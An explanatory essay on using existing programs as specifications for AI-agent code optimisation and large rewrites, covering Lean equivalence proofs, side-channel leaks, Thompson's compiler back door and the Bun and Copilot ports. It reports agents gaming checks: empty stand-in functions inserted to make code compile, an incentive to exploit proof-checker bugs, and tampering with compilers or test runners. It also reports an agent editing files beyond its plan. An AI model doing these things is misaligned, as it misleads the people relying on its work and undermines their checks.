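The answer is the largest length in the table. The program fills in each row by looking only through the rows it already has, so the work grows with n², which is 900 for a list of 30. On the 261 inputs used for timing, the running time fell from 1.424 seconds to about 0.32 milliseconds, a 4,468-fold speedup.

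The two programs store different things along the way, so the proof needs a lemma to connect them. Let r(s, p) be the reference's answer for the remaining numbers s when the last number taken was p. Let q(s, p) be the largest length in the table for s, counting only rows whose number is greater than p. The lemma is

q(s, p) = r(s, p) for every list s and every p, including the case where nothing has been taken yet

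Suppose that 3 and 5 remain and the last number taken was 4. The reference can take only the 5, so its answer is 1. The table gives a length of 2 for the 3 and a length of 1 for the 5, but only the 5 is greater than 4, so the answer is again 1.

The proof proceeds by induction on the length of the list. Both sides are 0 for an empty list. Now suppose that the lemma holds for s, and put a number x in front of s. If x is not greater than p, both programs ignore it. If it is greater, the two answers are

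reference: the larger of 1 + r(s, x) and r(s, p)

table: the larger of 1 + q(s, x) and q(s, p)

These are equal because the lemma holds for s. The step uses the lemma twice, once with p and once with x as the last number taken. An agent that tried to prove only the statement it wanted, in which no number has been taken yet, would get stuck here, so it has to find the more general lemma first.

When a proof attempt fails, the agent can't tell from the failure alone whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is incomplete. It has to decide whether to keep trying, look for another lemma, or change the program so that equivalence is easier to prove.

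### Results on small functions

An agent can always satisfy the equality requirement by returning f unchanged, so the useful measure is how much speed the agent gains. Ye and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 189 small Lean functions written for correctness, not speed. Codex produced a faster function with an accepted proof for 156 of them, including 21 on a second attempt.

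The typical gain was small. The median speedup was 1.117 times and the geometric mean was 1.851 times, counting unimproved functions as 1. A few very large gains raised the mean, including one of 128,292 times, where the agent replaced a long sum with a formula. Of the 156 improvements, 85 were 25% or less, and only 38 made a function more than twice as fast.

Some of those small improvements may be timing errors. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study that timed 500 pairs of identical programs and found an average "speedup" of 1.12. To reduce this effect, they timed the old and new functions in nine paired trials, in alternating order. A false improvement does less harm here than in the benchmarks that rely on tests, because the proof still holds and the function's results stay the same.

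The requirement to prove equivalence did not prevent agents from skipping work. One reference function looks for an element that makes up more than half of a list by counting every element and then searching the counts. The agent's version returns as soon as one count passes half the length, and runs 3.74 times as fast. The proof shows that the remaining elements don't matter, which a test can't do. It uses a lemma that the counts of two different elements can't add up to more than the length of the list, so no other element can also pass half.

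### Applications moved into Lean

Few applications in use are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built Aqueduct, a system of agents that translates programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. Three agents each translate the whole program using a different strategy, and other agents write tests that compare the translations with the original. A controller program picks the translation that agrees most with the original, and further agents repair it. The result, called a port, becomes the optimiser's reference implementation.

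The optimiser then chose functions to speed up in 17 of these ports. It produced 92 faster functions with accepted proofs, and the median speedup was 1.402. Several of the speedups came from removing repeated work. For example, Cheat, a program for looking up notes on commands, merges lists of notes so that a later note replaces an earlier one with the same title. For the titles tar, git, tar, it keeps git followed by the second tar. The port searched its whole result again before adding each note. The optimiser's version goes through the notes once, backwards, and remembers which titles it has seen. A careless rewrite could keep the first tar or change the order, but the equality proof rules out both errors.

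To see whether users would notice any of this, Ye and colleagues timed three typical tasks in each application, 51 in all. The average is the geometric mean, and values below 1 mean slower:

| Comparison | Faster functions | Faster tasks | Average speed on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised port against port | 92 of 92 | 47 of 51 | 1.120 |
| Port against original | 12 of 92 | 3 of 51 | 0.132 |
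| Optimised port against original | 15 of 92 | 3 of 51 | 0.148 |

The gain of 12% is much smaller than the gains on single functions because most of the running time is spent in other code. If functions that take 23% of the time become 1.864 times as fast, which was the average for the 92 functions, the whole task becomes about 1.12 times as fast.

The last row matters more for ordinary software. Even after optimisation, the ports took nearly seven times as long to run as the original programs, so a user who wants speed is better off with the original. The experiment shows that agents can find and prove improvements in code structured like real applications, but moving a program into Lean to optimise it currently slows it down far more than the optimisation speeds it up.

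Ye and colleagues suggest a way around this for Rust. An existing tool, Aeneas, translates a subset of Rust into Lean functions, so an agent could rewrite the Rust code, translate both versions and prove the translations equal. Users would still run the native Rust program, but the team would have to trust the translation.

### Special cases with a guard

Full equality still allows a specialised program, such as Jitskit's array for closely packed whole numbers, if the program checks its assumption first. Let P be a condition that a program can test, and g a fast function that is correct whenever P holds. The agent proves that

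if P(x) holds, then f(x) = g(x)

and builds the replacement

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise

Therefore h(x) = f(x) for every x. The proof also rules out a guard that checks the wrong thing, such as the one in GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which checked only the input's shape.

A guard costs time on every call. If P holds for a share s of the calls, the guarded version is faster on average when

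s × (time of f − time of g) > time to check P

If f takes 100 microseconds, g takes 10 and the check takes 5, checking P first and using g when it holds is faster on average than always using f, provided P holds for more than about 6% of calls. If the callers guarantee P, the team can use g alone and skip the check. But a later change to a caller could break the guarantee, so somebody has to prove it or keep checking it.

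A proof also makes it safe to show the agent examples of the workload. If the agent stores their answers in a lookup table, the proof must show that the program still returns the same result as before for every input, so the table can affect only speed. The table can still make a benchmark misleading, because the program may be faster on the examples but not in real use. Ye and colleagues kept the timing inputs hidden from the agent for this reason, and did not test how much faster the program would be if the agent specialised it for the workload.

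### What lies outside the proof

The proofs cover only functions whose effects Lean can describe. These include functions that change stored state or raise an error, since Lean represents both as part of the result. They don't include functions that read or write files or use the network. Ye and colleagues therefore left that code unchanged, which limited how much they could speed up the applications.

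A proof of equivalence can cover a program's effects, such as writing to a file, by modelling the program as a function from the answers it receives, such as the contents of a file, to the requests it makes and the result it returns. Two versions are equivalent if they make the same requests and return the same result whenever they receive the same answers. This definition would protect a log line that a shop's accountant reads, but it would also stop an optimiser from combining ten small writes into one.

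The theorem is about Lean's definition of a function, while users run the compiled program. Lean's compiler has no correctness proof like CompCert's, so a compiler bug can make two functions behave differently even when a proof shows they are equal. Irving found the wrong 64-bit subtraction, and an earlier bug of the same kind, through ordinary unit tests. Ye and colleagues' timing program also compares the two functions' outputs on every timed input, which would catch some compiler bugs. A team that has an equality proof should still run its old tests on the compiled program.

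Compiled Lean programs also depend on a runtime, a library of C and C++ code for tasks such as reserving memory. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tried to break the Lean version of zlib with 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it found one in the runtime. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could wrap round from a huge number to a tiny one, making the program write past the end of its buffer. The agent also found that a small malicious file could crash the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything.

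The proof checker can itself have bugs. On 28 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. An optimiser that searches for accepted proofs has an incentive to exploit such a bug. Running a second, separately written checker makes this harder, although according to the release note, one proof could exploit faults in both checkers.

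No proof connects the ports to the original programs. The ports of 40 projects were run on 18,642 tests that the originals passed and the porting agents had never seen. They passed 16,345, or 87.68%. Ports by a single agent without Aqueduct's testing and repair passed 68.17%. Results varied widely by project. The port of 7zip, an archive program with about 253,000 lines of code, passed only 62.74%, although it passed 93% of the tests that Aqueduct's agents had written.

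The agents' own tests also missed many faults. When Ye and colleagues planted 190 small errors in the original programs, the tests detected 101. This result is better than it first appears, because some planted errors may never affect a program's output, and on a smaller set the agents' tests detected more errors than the hidden tests did. Still, a port that passes every test may differ from its original in ways that nobody has seen.

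### Keeping the mistakes

The main objection to using an existing program as the specification is that the optimised port must reproduce every error in the unoptimised port. Requiring the two to be equal protects bugs and accidental behaviour as strictly as the behaviour people need. By design, this requirement has the same weakness as a specification copied from the program's code.

Bugs are the easier part of the problem. A team can correct f first, in a separate change that a person reviews, and then ask for an f′ that equals the corrected version. That way, nobody has to judge a bug fix and a new algorithm at the same time. If the agent finds a bug while optimising, it can report it and leave the behaviour alone. The team still needs another way to find bugs, because the proof will never reveal one that f and f′ share.

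Accidental behaviour is harder to handle, because preserving it can rule out most of the possible speedup. If MIT's find function happens to search from the front, every replacement must return the first matching position. Similarly, a database would have to keep its old row order after its storage layout changed, and a parallel sum would have to round exactly as the old one did.

How much accidental behaviour matters depends on who uses the program. Hyrum's law suggests that in a library with thousands of users, somebody relies on many of these behaviours, and the programs that broke when glibc changed its sorting function are a reason to keep them. A new port has no users who rely on its accidental differences from the original, and each difference is likely to surprise people who knew the original program.

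### Relations weaker than equality

The usual reply to this objection is to require less than equality. The agent proves

R(f(x), f′(x)) for every permitted input x

where R is a relation that says which differences are acceptable. R might allow decimal results to differ by up to one part in a million, or let two lists differ in the order of their elements. Ye and colleagues propose this for rounding, for the order of independent operations and for how a program groups its writes, but their experiments used only equality.

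Leroy gives an extreme example in which the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. The compiled program behaves differently from the source but still satisfies the specification. Requiring only that the compiled program satisfy the specification gives the optimiser the most freedom, but the proof then depends on the specification of that one application and may have to be redone entirely if the specification changes.

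A weaker relation also means that somebody again has to decide what R should allow, a problem that equality avoided. If R accepts any two date-sorted lists of the same orders, it has the same gap as the shop's second written specification, and the proof checker still won't detect it. Similarly, a valid proof could show that the softmax kernel that returns only zeros stays within KernelBench's tolerance.

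Even a sensible tolerance can fail when a caller makes a decision based on the result. If the old function computes a basket's total as 100.00 and the new one computes 99.9999, the difference is one part in a million, but a shop that offers free delivery from 100.00 will now charge that customer for delivery. A team that proves the two functions equal can replace the old one anywhere without looking at its callers, but if it proves only a weaker relation, it has to check that each caller tolerates the difference.

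Repeated optimisation is harder to check when each rewrite only has to match within a tolerance. If f equals f′ and f′ equals f″, then f equals f″, so the last version in a chain of proved rewrites still equals the original. But ten rewrites that each stay within 1% of the previous version can together change a result by more than 10%, since 1.01¹⁰ is about 1.105. A team that allows a tolerance therefore has to compare every new version with the original f, and keep f in the codebase long after it has been replaced.

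Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a loose relation can let a rewrite drop behaviour that callers rely on, and they recommend deriving R from what callers observe. In an old codebase, nobody has a full list of what callers observe. Still, writing R can be much easier than writing a specification from scratch if the team starts from equality and adds exceptions. The shop could require identical results everywhere except in one monthly report, where orders with the same date may appear in any sequence. If the team forgets an exception, the program stays slower than it could have been. A mistaken exception can still harm users, but reviewers have only one sentence about one report to check.

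## What correct outputs leave unprotected

A program can return an acceptable result every time and still reveal one user's data to another, or be so tangled that nobody can safely change it next year. A functional specification prevents neither, because it only limits the result of each run.

### Refinement and secrecy

Suppose a specification lets a program output either 0 or 1 whatever a person's salary is, perhaps to choose between two advertisements. One program that satisfies this specification outputs 0 if the salary is even and 1 if it is odd. It is a valid refinement because it outputs only 0 or 1, but anyone who sees the output learns whether the salary is odd or even. If the program makes twenty such choices, it can output a different binary digit of the salary each time and reveal any salary below about a million.

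An optimiser looking for speed has no reason to pick this program, since always outputting 0 is at least as fast. But a specification that leaves a choice open doesn't limit what information the program may use to make that choice, and secret data is sometimes the quickest to access.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is. Removing the first two options leaves a system that always outputs h. Refinement allows this change because the original system could already produce every output of the new one.

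Nobody can find such a leak by looking at one run. If h is 7 and the program outputs 1, a harmless program that always outputs 1 would have done the same. The leak appears only in comparison with a run in which h is 6 and the output is 0. The standard definition of secrecy, called noninterference, therefore compares pairs of runs. It requires that secrets have no effect on what people without access to them can observe. For a program p with a public input l and a secret input h, where p(l, h) is the output the public sees, the condition is

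p(l, h₁) = p(l, h₂) for every l, h₁ and h₂

Most specifications, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", can be checked one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a condition on a program's whole set of possible runs. Examples include noninterference and an average response time below one second over all runs. In the second example, whether a two-second run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

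Refinement only removes possible runs, so it can't break a rule about single runs, but it can break a hyperproperty. If the equation above applies to every pair of possible runs, it still holds after refinement, because removing runs can't create a new mismatched pair. Weaker rules, which allow unpredictable outputs as long as the unpredictability hides the secret, may no longer hold. In the system that could output 0, 1 or h, refinement removed the runs that hid h.

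A verifier built for single runs can still check noninterference. The programmer joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, gives both copies the same public inputs and lets their secret inputs differ. The verifier then has to prove that the public outputs match.

If the outputs of an existing program f don't depend on its secrets in this sense, and a proof shows that f′(x) = f(x) for every x, then the outputs of f′ don't depend on the secrets either. Proving a weaker relation than equality may not guarantee this. For example, if the relation allows the two programs to return the same list elements in different orders, the order that f′ returns can reveal a secret.

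### Chlipala's self-improving compiler

In 2026 Chlipala, who had argued for leaving the order of database rows unspecified, described how such freedom can let secrets leak. He considers a compiler that improves itself. Researchers in AI safety worry that an AI system designing its own successors could amplify a small flaw with each generation, and Chlipala proposes compilers as a version of the problem that engineers can study now.

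A compiler is a program, so it can compile itself, and the result may run faster. Let c be the compiler's source code and C₀ its first executable version, and suppose somebody has proved both correct, meaning that every program they compile gives the same outputs as its source. Compiling c with C₀ gives a new compiler C₁, which behaves like c and is therefore also correct. Compiling c with C₁ gives a correct C₂, and by induction every later compiler is correct. CakeML, an existing verified compiler, already compiles itself. Chlipala's proposed compiler would also search through many alternative programs in parallel, so a faster version could try more of them in the same time.

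The induction carries forward only the proved property, which here concerns outputs. Chlipala illustrates what this omits with an email server. When an employee asks for the messages in his inbox, the specification lets the server list them in any order, so it can return them in storage order, as with database rows. But the specification also lets the server read the boss's inbox and choose the order based on what it finds there. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so one list can encode the answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about the boss's mail.

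This can happen without bad intent. If all the inboxes share a disk, where a new message is stored may depend on which messages other people have deleted. Storage order, the seemingly harmless optimisation that justified the freedom, then reveals a little about their mail.

A compiler that runs as a service for customers with confidential source code has the same problem. Each source program has many correct translations, and the specification leaves the choice open so that the compiler can optimise. The compiler could therefore let one customer's code influence another customer's translation. Requiring a single fixed translation would stop the leak but also prevent the compiler from improving.

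### Time and memory

Chlipala argues that fixing the order of the messages would still not be enough, because the time the server takes to answer may depend on the boss's inbox. Running time is a side channel, meaning a way information leaks other than through the program's intended output.

An optimiser can make a password check less secure without changing its outputs. Suppose the original version compares all eight characters of a guess with the stored password, even after finding a mismatch, and a faster version stops at the first mismatch. The two versions accept exactly the same guesses, so they can be proved equivalent, but the faster one takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. An attacker can use this difference to find the password one character at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 different guesses instead of about 209 billion,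 though the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to average out random delays.

The majority-element function sped up by Ye and colleagues' agent stops counting early, so its running time can depend on the order of the list. This is harmless for most lists, but if the list held secret votes in the order people cast them, the running time would reveal something about that order.

Two runs can even give the same answer in the same total time and still differ in when they write to memory. If the email server shares a cloud machine with a spy's program, the spy may detect the pattern. Noninterference can cover all of these leaks if "what the public sees" includes the running time and the sequence of memory accesses as well as the output. Whoever writes the specification has to know that these channels exist, and the verifier needs a machine model that includes them.

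### A menu of safe behaviours

Chlipala's remedy lies between a specification that leaves choices open at every step and one that allows only one behaviour. People define a menu of deterministic functions, each of which is safe, and the system picks exactly one of them. After that it has no choices left. For the email server, the menu might contain sorting by date, by sender and by size. The condition is then

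there is one function g on the menu such that every list the server returns is g(the user's own messages)

Under the loose specification, the server could choose the order separately for each request, after looking at everyone's mail. Under the stricter one, it must choose g before any request arrives, and g cannot read the boss's inbox. Chlipala's group has used a similar rule to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. Each run of the compiler must settle on one deterministic behaviour, and only non-secret data may influence that choice.

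If the system chooses a function after seeing secrets, the choice itself can leak information about them. Choosing one of 1,024 functions can reveal up to ten bits. That may be tolerable once, but a compiler that chooses again every night could reveal up to 3,650 bits in a year. The rule that only non-secret data may influence the choice is therefore as important as the list of permitted functions.

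Somebody also has to write the menu. This is fairly easy for secrecy, because a single rule, "any function of the user's own messages", can define the menu for the whole server once somebody has decided whose data is secret from whom. The menu still needs an ordinary functional specification alongside it, since a function that returns an empty list also reveals nothing. Other kinds of safety may have no such rule. Chlipala gives the example of a system that designs factories from a menu in which "we may somehow know" that every function respects human rights. The menu doesn't help with the hard part, which is how anyone could know this.

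A menu of functions from messages to lists doesn't cover running time or memory access either. Two programs that sort by date count as the same item, even if one runs more slowly whenever the boss has mail. To distinguish them, each item would also have to describe running time and memory accesses. This can still leave room for optimisation, because the menu can allow any running time that depends only on public data. The optimiser may then make the password check faster, provided the check takes the same time for every guess of the same length.

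The server will still lose some speed because it has to sort a user's messages before answering, which is the work Chlipala wanted databases to avoid. The sorting is needed because storage order on a shared disk doesn't depend only on that user's messages. He presents the menu as his closest approach so far to a reusable solution, and as a problem worth researching.

### The erased password

Compilers have been removing security measures in this way for decades. D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, collected standard optimisations that researchers have proved correct but that can make a secure program insecure. Their best-known example is a function that handles a password:

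```
read the password into pwd
compute a hash of pwd
fill pwd with zeros
return the hash
```

A hash is a scrambled code from which it is hard to recover the password. The programmer fills pwd with zeros to remove the password from memory. But the compiler finds that no later step reads pwd, so the zeros can't affect the returned hash. Under the as-if rule it may delete the step that writes them, and GCC does so by default when optimisation is on. The password then stays in memory until other data overwrites it, and an attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere in the program may be able to read it.

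Unlike the Linux function that lost its null check, this code contains no undefined behaviour and no mistake. The correctness proof doesn't cover the problem because it models the program but not the machine that runs it. In the model, a function's variables cease to exist when the function returns, but in a real computer their bits stay where they were. D'Silva and colleagues note that such models usually leave out time and power consumption too.

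Their other examples do not depend on deleting code. A compiler may copy a small function into the one that calls it, which can keep a password in memory for longer. It may load a secret value before checking whether the user has the right privileges, because that order is usually faster. It may simplify one of two branches that a programmer deliberately made equally slow, and the running time then reveals which branch the program took. D'Silva and colleagues derived these cases by reasoning about code, which shows that they can happen but not how often they do.

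Programmers can protect a particular line with special functions, such as Microsoft's SecureZeroMemory, or by marking a variable "volatile". Both require the programmer to foresee the optimisation, and D'Silva and colleagues report that developers often misuse "volatile" and that compilers sometimes get it wrong. Switching off all optimisation can make a program about five times slower. D'Silva and colleagues would rather prove optimisations correct against a more detailed model of the machine, in which the contents of memory after a function returns count as observable.

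It is also unclear who should fix such faults. Xu, Lu and colleagues write in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect programmers to know every assumption in the language's rules, while programmers may wrongly assume that the compiled code is as secure as the source code they wrote.

An AI agent can make the same deletion in the source code, since removing assignments that nothing reads is routine clean-up, and the tests would still pass. Goel and colleagues' method, which undoes every edit that no test requires, would also remove a newly added wiping step unless a test inspected memory after the function returned.

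### The tools that build and check the code

All the checks described so far rely on other programs, such as compilers, test runners and proof checkers. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker could use a compiler to defeat any inspection of source code. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, gave the lecture on receiving the Turing Award. The attack has four steps:

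1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Change it again so that, when it compiles the compiler itself, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile the altered source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original source.

The login program and the compiler both now have clean source code. But whenever anyone uses the installed compiler to compile the clean compiler source, the new compiler contains both changes and adds the secret password to every login program it compiles. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, ran Thompson's original code on a simulated computer of the period, and the attack worked as described. In 2009 a worm called Induc spread in a related way, by infecting the compiler for the Delphi language.

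Thompson's attack uses the same induction as Chlipala's argument. Each compiler passes its properties on to the next, so a back door persists as reliably as correctness does. Chlipala's argument therefore needs a correct first executable, C₀, as well as correct source code. If an unverified compiler produced C₀, a proof about the source doesn't rule out a back door.

One defence is to compile the compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, use the resulting compiler to compile the source again, and compare the final program with the official compiler. If the compiler always gives the same output for the same source, any difference is suspicious. A compiler that searches at random, or until time runs out, would give different outputs anyway, so the comparison would work only if engineers could replay the search exactly.

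Even if nobody is attacking, an optimiser can make a faulty program pass by changing the tools. An agent told to shorten a project's build, for example, may change the compiler's settings, the test runner or the program that measures speed. The agent must therefore be kept from changing these tools, as well as the specification and the tests. If a team wants a faster compiler or test runner, it can make that a separate task and judge the result with the old version. The protected set has to end somewhere, because the same attack, as Thompson pointed out, works on the loader that starts programs and on the microcode inside a processor. As with proof checkers, teams can keep the part they must trust small or compare two independently written tools.

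### Code that people can still change

Functional specifications also rarely cover maintainability, which is how easily programmers can understand and change code. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to extend a C++ addition function to four types of number. Of the 23 set-ups tested, 17 wrote a separate copy for each type, although one general definition would have handled them all. Both versions pass every test, but the copied version needs another copy for each new type. Across 21 tasks, 13.3% of the results passed all the functional tests but failed a hidden check of the code's structure. Zhu and colleagues chose which patterns these checks look for, and some programmers would not object to four one-line copies.

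The problem can grow as agents build on their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems whose requirements expanded in stages and specified only the program's outward behaviour. It measured "erosion", roughly the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source Python projects. Prompts asking for better code made the initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline.

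It is less clear whether this makes later work harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. Agents then attempted a further task, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, they succeeded less often with the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity did not explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the rewritten code had changed how the program checked inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the original raised an error.

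Such a change alters behaviour in a way the tests missed, so a proof of equivalence that covered errors would have ruled it out. But these changes account for only part of the gap. A language model that examined the failures linked about a fifth of them to such changes.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using sequences of three tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when building on their own earlier changes than when building on the developers'. But in 68% of cases, the agent's code was already failing hidden tests from earlier tasks. Where it passed them all, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. Most of the measured drop therefore came from incorrect behaviour, not poor structure. The projects were small, with a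 median of 1,744 lines, and no task built on more than two earlier changes, so the result may not hold for a large codebase after years of such changes.

In both studies, agents did the later work. People may find the same code harder to follow. *Beyond the 'Diff'* uses "cognitive debt" to mean a developer's gradual loss of understanding of a system as agents change it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agents did only about 17% of the maintenance on the files they had created. It also found that developers change AI-written files less often than human-written ones after merging them. The files may need fewer changes, or developers may avoid them because they are hard to understand.

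Adding a measure of readability to the specification helps somewhat. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent agents a message after each edit, listing any changed function with more than six independent paths. On SlopCodeBench, this cut the erosion score of GPT-6 Luna's code from 0.696 to almost zero, compared with a reminder without measurements. It had no detectable effect on hidden correctness tests.

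Much of that improvement may come from splitting functions. A function with eleven yes-or-no decisions has a complexity of 12 and counts as eroded. If an agent splits it into two functions, with five and six decisions, neither counts as eroded, although a reader still has to follow all eleven. When Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the reduction remained for three of the four models. The code from those three models did contain 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so some of it had become simpler.

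A team with a readable program and an automatic way to prove equivalence can avoid scoring readability. It keeps the readable version as the reference implementation and generates the fast version from it, as CryptOpt does with machine instructions. Programmers edit only the readable version and rerun the optimiser after each change. This fails if the proof needs a new idea each time, because a small edit could then leave the team without a fast version until somebody finds a new proof.

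## Whole-codebase rewrites and human review

In 2026 several teams used agents to rewrite entire applications, usually in another programming language. They checked the new programs mainly by running tests and comparing them with the old ones, not by proving equivalence. Almost every line changed, so the teams' accounts give some idea of how well an old program and its tests work as a specification.

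### Bun

Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to port its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

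The old source code served as the specification for the program's structure, and the test suite as the specification for its behaviour. Agents translated each of the 1,448 Zig files into a matching Rust file, following a guide that paired patterns in the two languages. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite of about 1.4 million individual checks on Linux could test either version.

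No test could run until the new code compiled, so compiling was the main automatic check. Agents told to get the code to compile began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. Two reviewing agents also checked each piece of work, seeing the changed lines but not the writer's reasoning. Sumner told these reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the stand-ins stopped within a few hours.

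Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. By 8 July the port had 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work), all since fixed. Sumner describes four of them:

| Where the versions differed | Zig | Rust | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check that also did some work | Did the work in every build | Skipped the work in release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
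| Certain text with an odd number of bytes | Ignored the last byte | Crashed | Reading such text stopped the program |
| Limit on stored file names | 8.4 million | 270,272 | Large projects crashed |
| Colour markers in messages | Converted before inserting names | Converted afterwards | "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In the first example, the code that added a file to a list was inside a check that the addition had worked. Zig always evaluates such a check, but the Rust version used a kind that the compiler removes from release builds, so those builds never added the file.

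The lower limit on file names came instead from an agent that had written 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment describing the number as a stand-in. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where the much higher limit had kept the error from occurring.

The agents could run the whole test suite while they worked, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing hidden tests. The ports to Lean failed about one in eight of their hidden tests. There is about one known regression for every 28,000 lines of Zig, but in July most users could get the new version only as a preview, so others may have appeared since. One large application, Claude Code, was already using it. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in an installed copy. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise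 "barely anyone noticed".

The new version also fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 MB. Requiring identical behaviour in every respect would have ruled out these improvements.

A much stricter comparison is practical for some programs. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to port a JavaScript parser and compiler from C++ to Rust, and required each to produce output byte-for-byte identical to the original's. The developer reports no regressions. But that port was about a thirtieth of the size of Bun's, and the developer directed it through hundreds of small prompts, so the stricter comparison may not explain the better result.

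### Copying a running system

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime, which manages an AI agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application acts as a specification, but adds that the old system's hidden behaviour "is exactly what agents miss". One reason, according to *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), is that some of an old system's constraints are outside the repository, including what other teams have come to expect.

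Sumner replaced everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages, and somebody must later remove it. GitHub accepted that extra work and ported one component at a time. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took 128 pull requests, with automated testing and human review. Engineer's Codex counts 135 releases during the port. In a gradual port, users try each new part soon after it is written, and a new fault is probably in one of the latest parts.

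Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. He estimates that it took about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time. To read all 800,000 lines in three 40-hour weeks, he would have had to read about 6,700 an hour. Colleagues also reviewed the work, but the pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all the code. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime in its standard form is three to six times as fast as the old one, but these benchmarks measure speed and can't show whether the hidden behaviour was preserved.

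Claude took about a week to write a first Rust version of the core of Anthropic's Messages API, which customers' programs use to reach Claude. But Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that checking a live system can be harder than writing it, because users rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the old Python one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

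Such a comparison covers only the requests that somebody tries, and a request that charges a customer can't simply be run twice. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes a Claude Code plug-in meant to measure how much its comparison misses. After a person approves the plan, the plug-in runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, generates additional unusual cases, and plants faults to see whether the tests catch them. Its best verdict, "PROVEN", is based on test results, not a mathematical proof.

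### A new behaviour in 189 files

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change that, unlike a port, had no old program to imitate. The codebase is a coding agent that runs inside the VS Code editor and consists of 717,725 lines of TypeScript. Joël Abenhaïm wrote it, and his company distributes it.

The code depended on an invariant, meaning a condition that must always hold: the panel showing an AI request stays open until the request finishes. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel, let the request continue, and reopen the panel later with no text lost or repeated. No existing test described this behaviour. The work followed a fixed protocol:

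1. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, turned a request in ordinary language into a detailed specification.
2. In 14 fresh sessions, it compared the specification with the source code and made about 85 corrections. The number of files to change grew from 110 to 160.
3. When the last of these sessions found nothing to correct, Abenhaïm froze the specification, by then 55 pages long.
4. The agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours, and nobody inspected it. A further session fixed errors found by the compiler and the unit tests.
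5. In 17 more sessions, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. It stopped after two sessions in a row found nothing.

The job took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm did not run the program until the end. The new behaviour worked, the project's older tests still passed, and about thirty further working sessions revealed no bug.

If those thirty sessions were a random sample of normal use, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one session in ten goes wrong. That is a loose bound for a program people use all day, and it is looser still for faults that depend on exact timing, such as closing the panel just as new text arrives, which was one of the main difficulties of the task.

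The stopping rule is also weak evidence that no faults remained. The fifth checking session found only 2 faults, but the next three found 7, 8 and 13. Sessions 12 to 14 found 4 each, and session 15 found 10. So a session that finds few faults can leave many behind. Every session also used the same model, which may miss the same fault each time.

Freezing the specification did not keep the change within the planned files either. The plan listed 160 files, but the agent changed 189. If the extra edits were all necessary, the specification was still incomplete after 14 rounds of correction.

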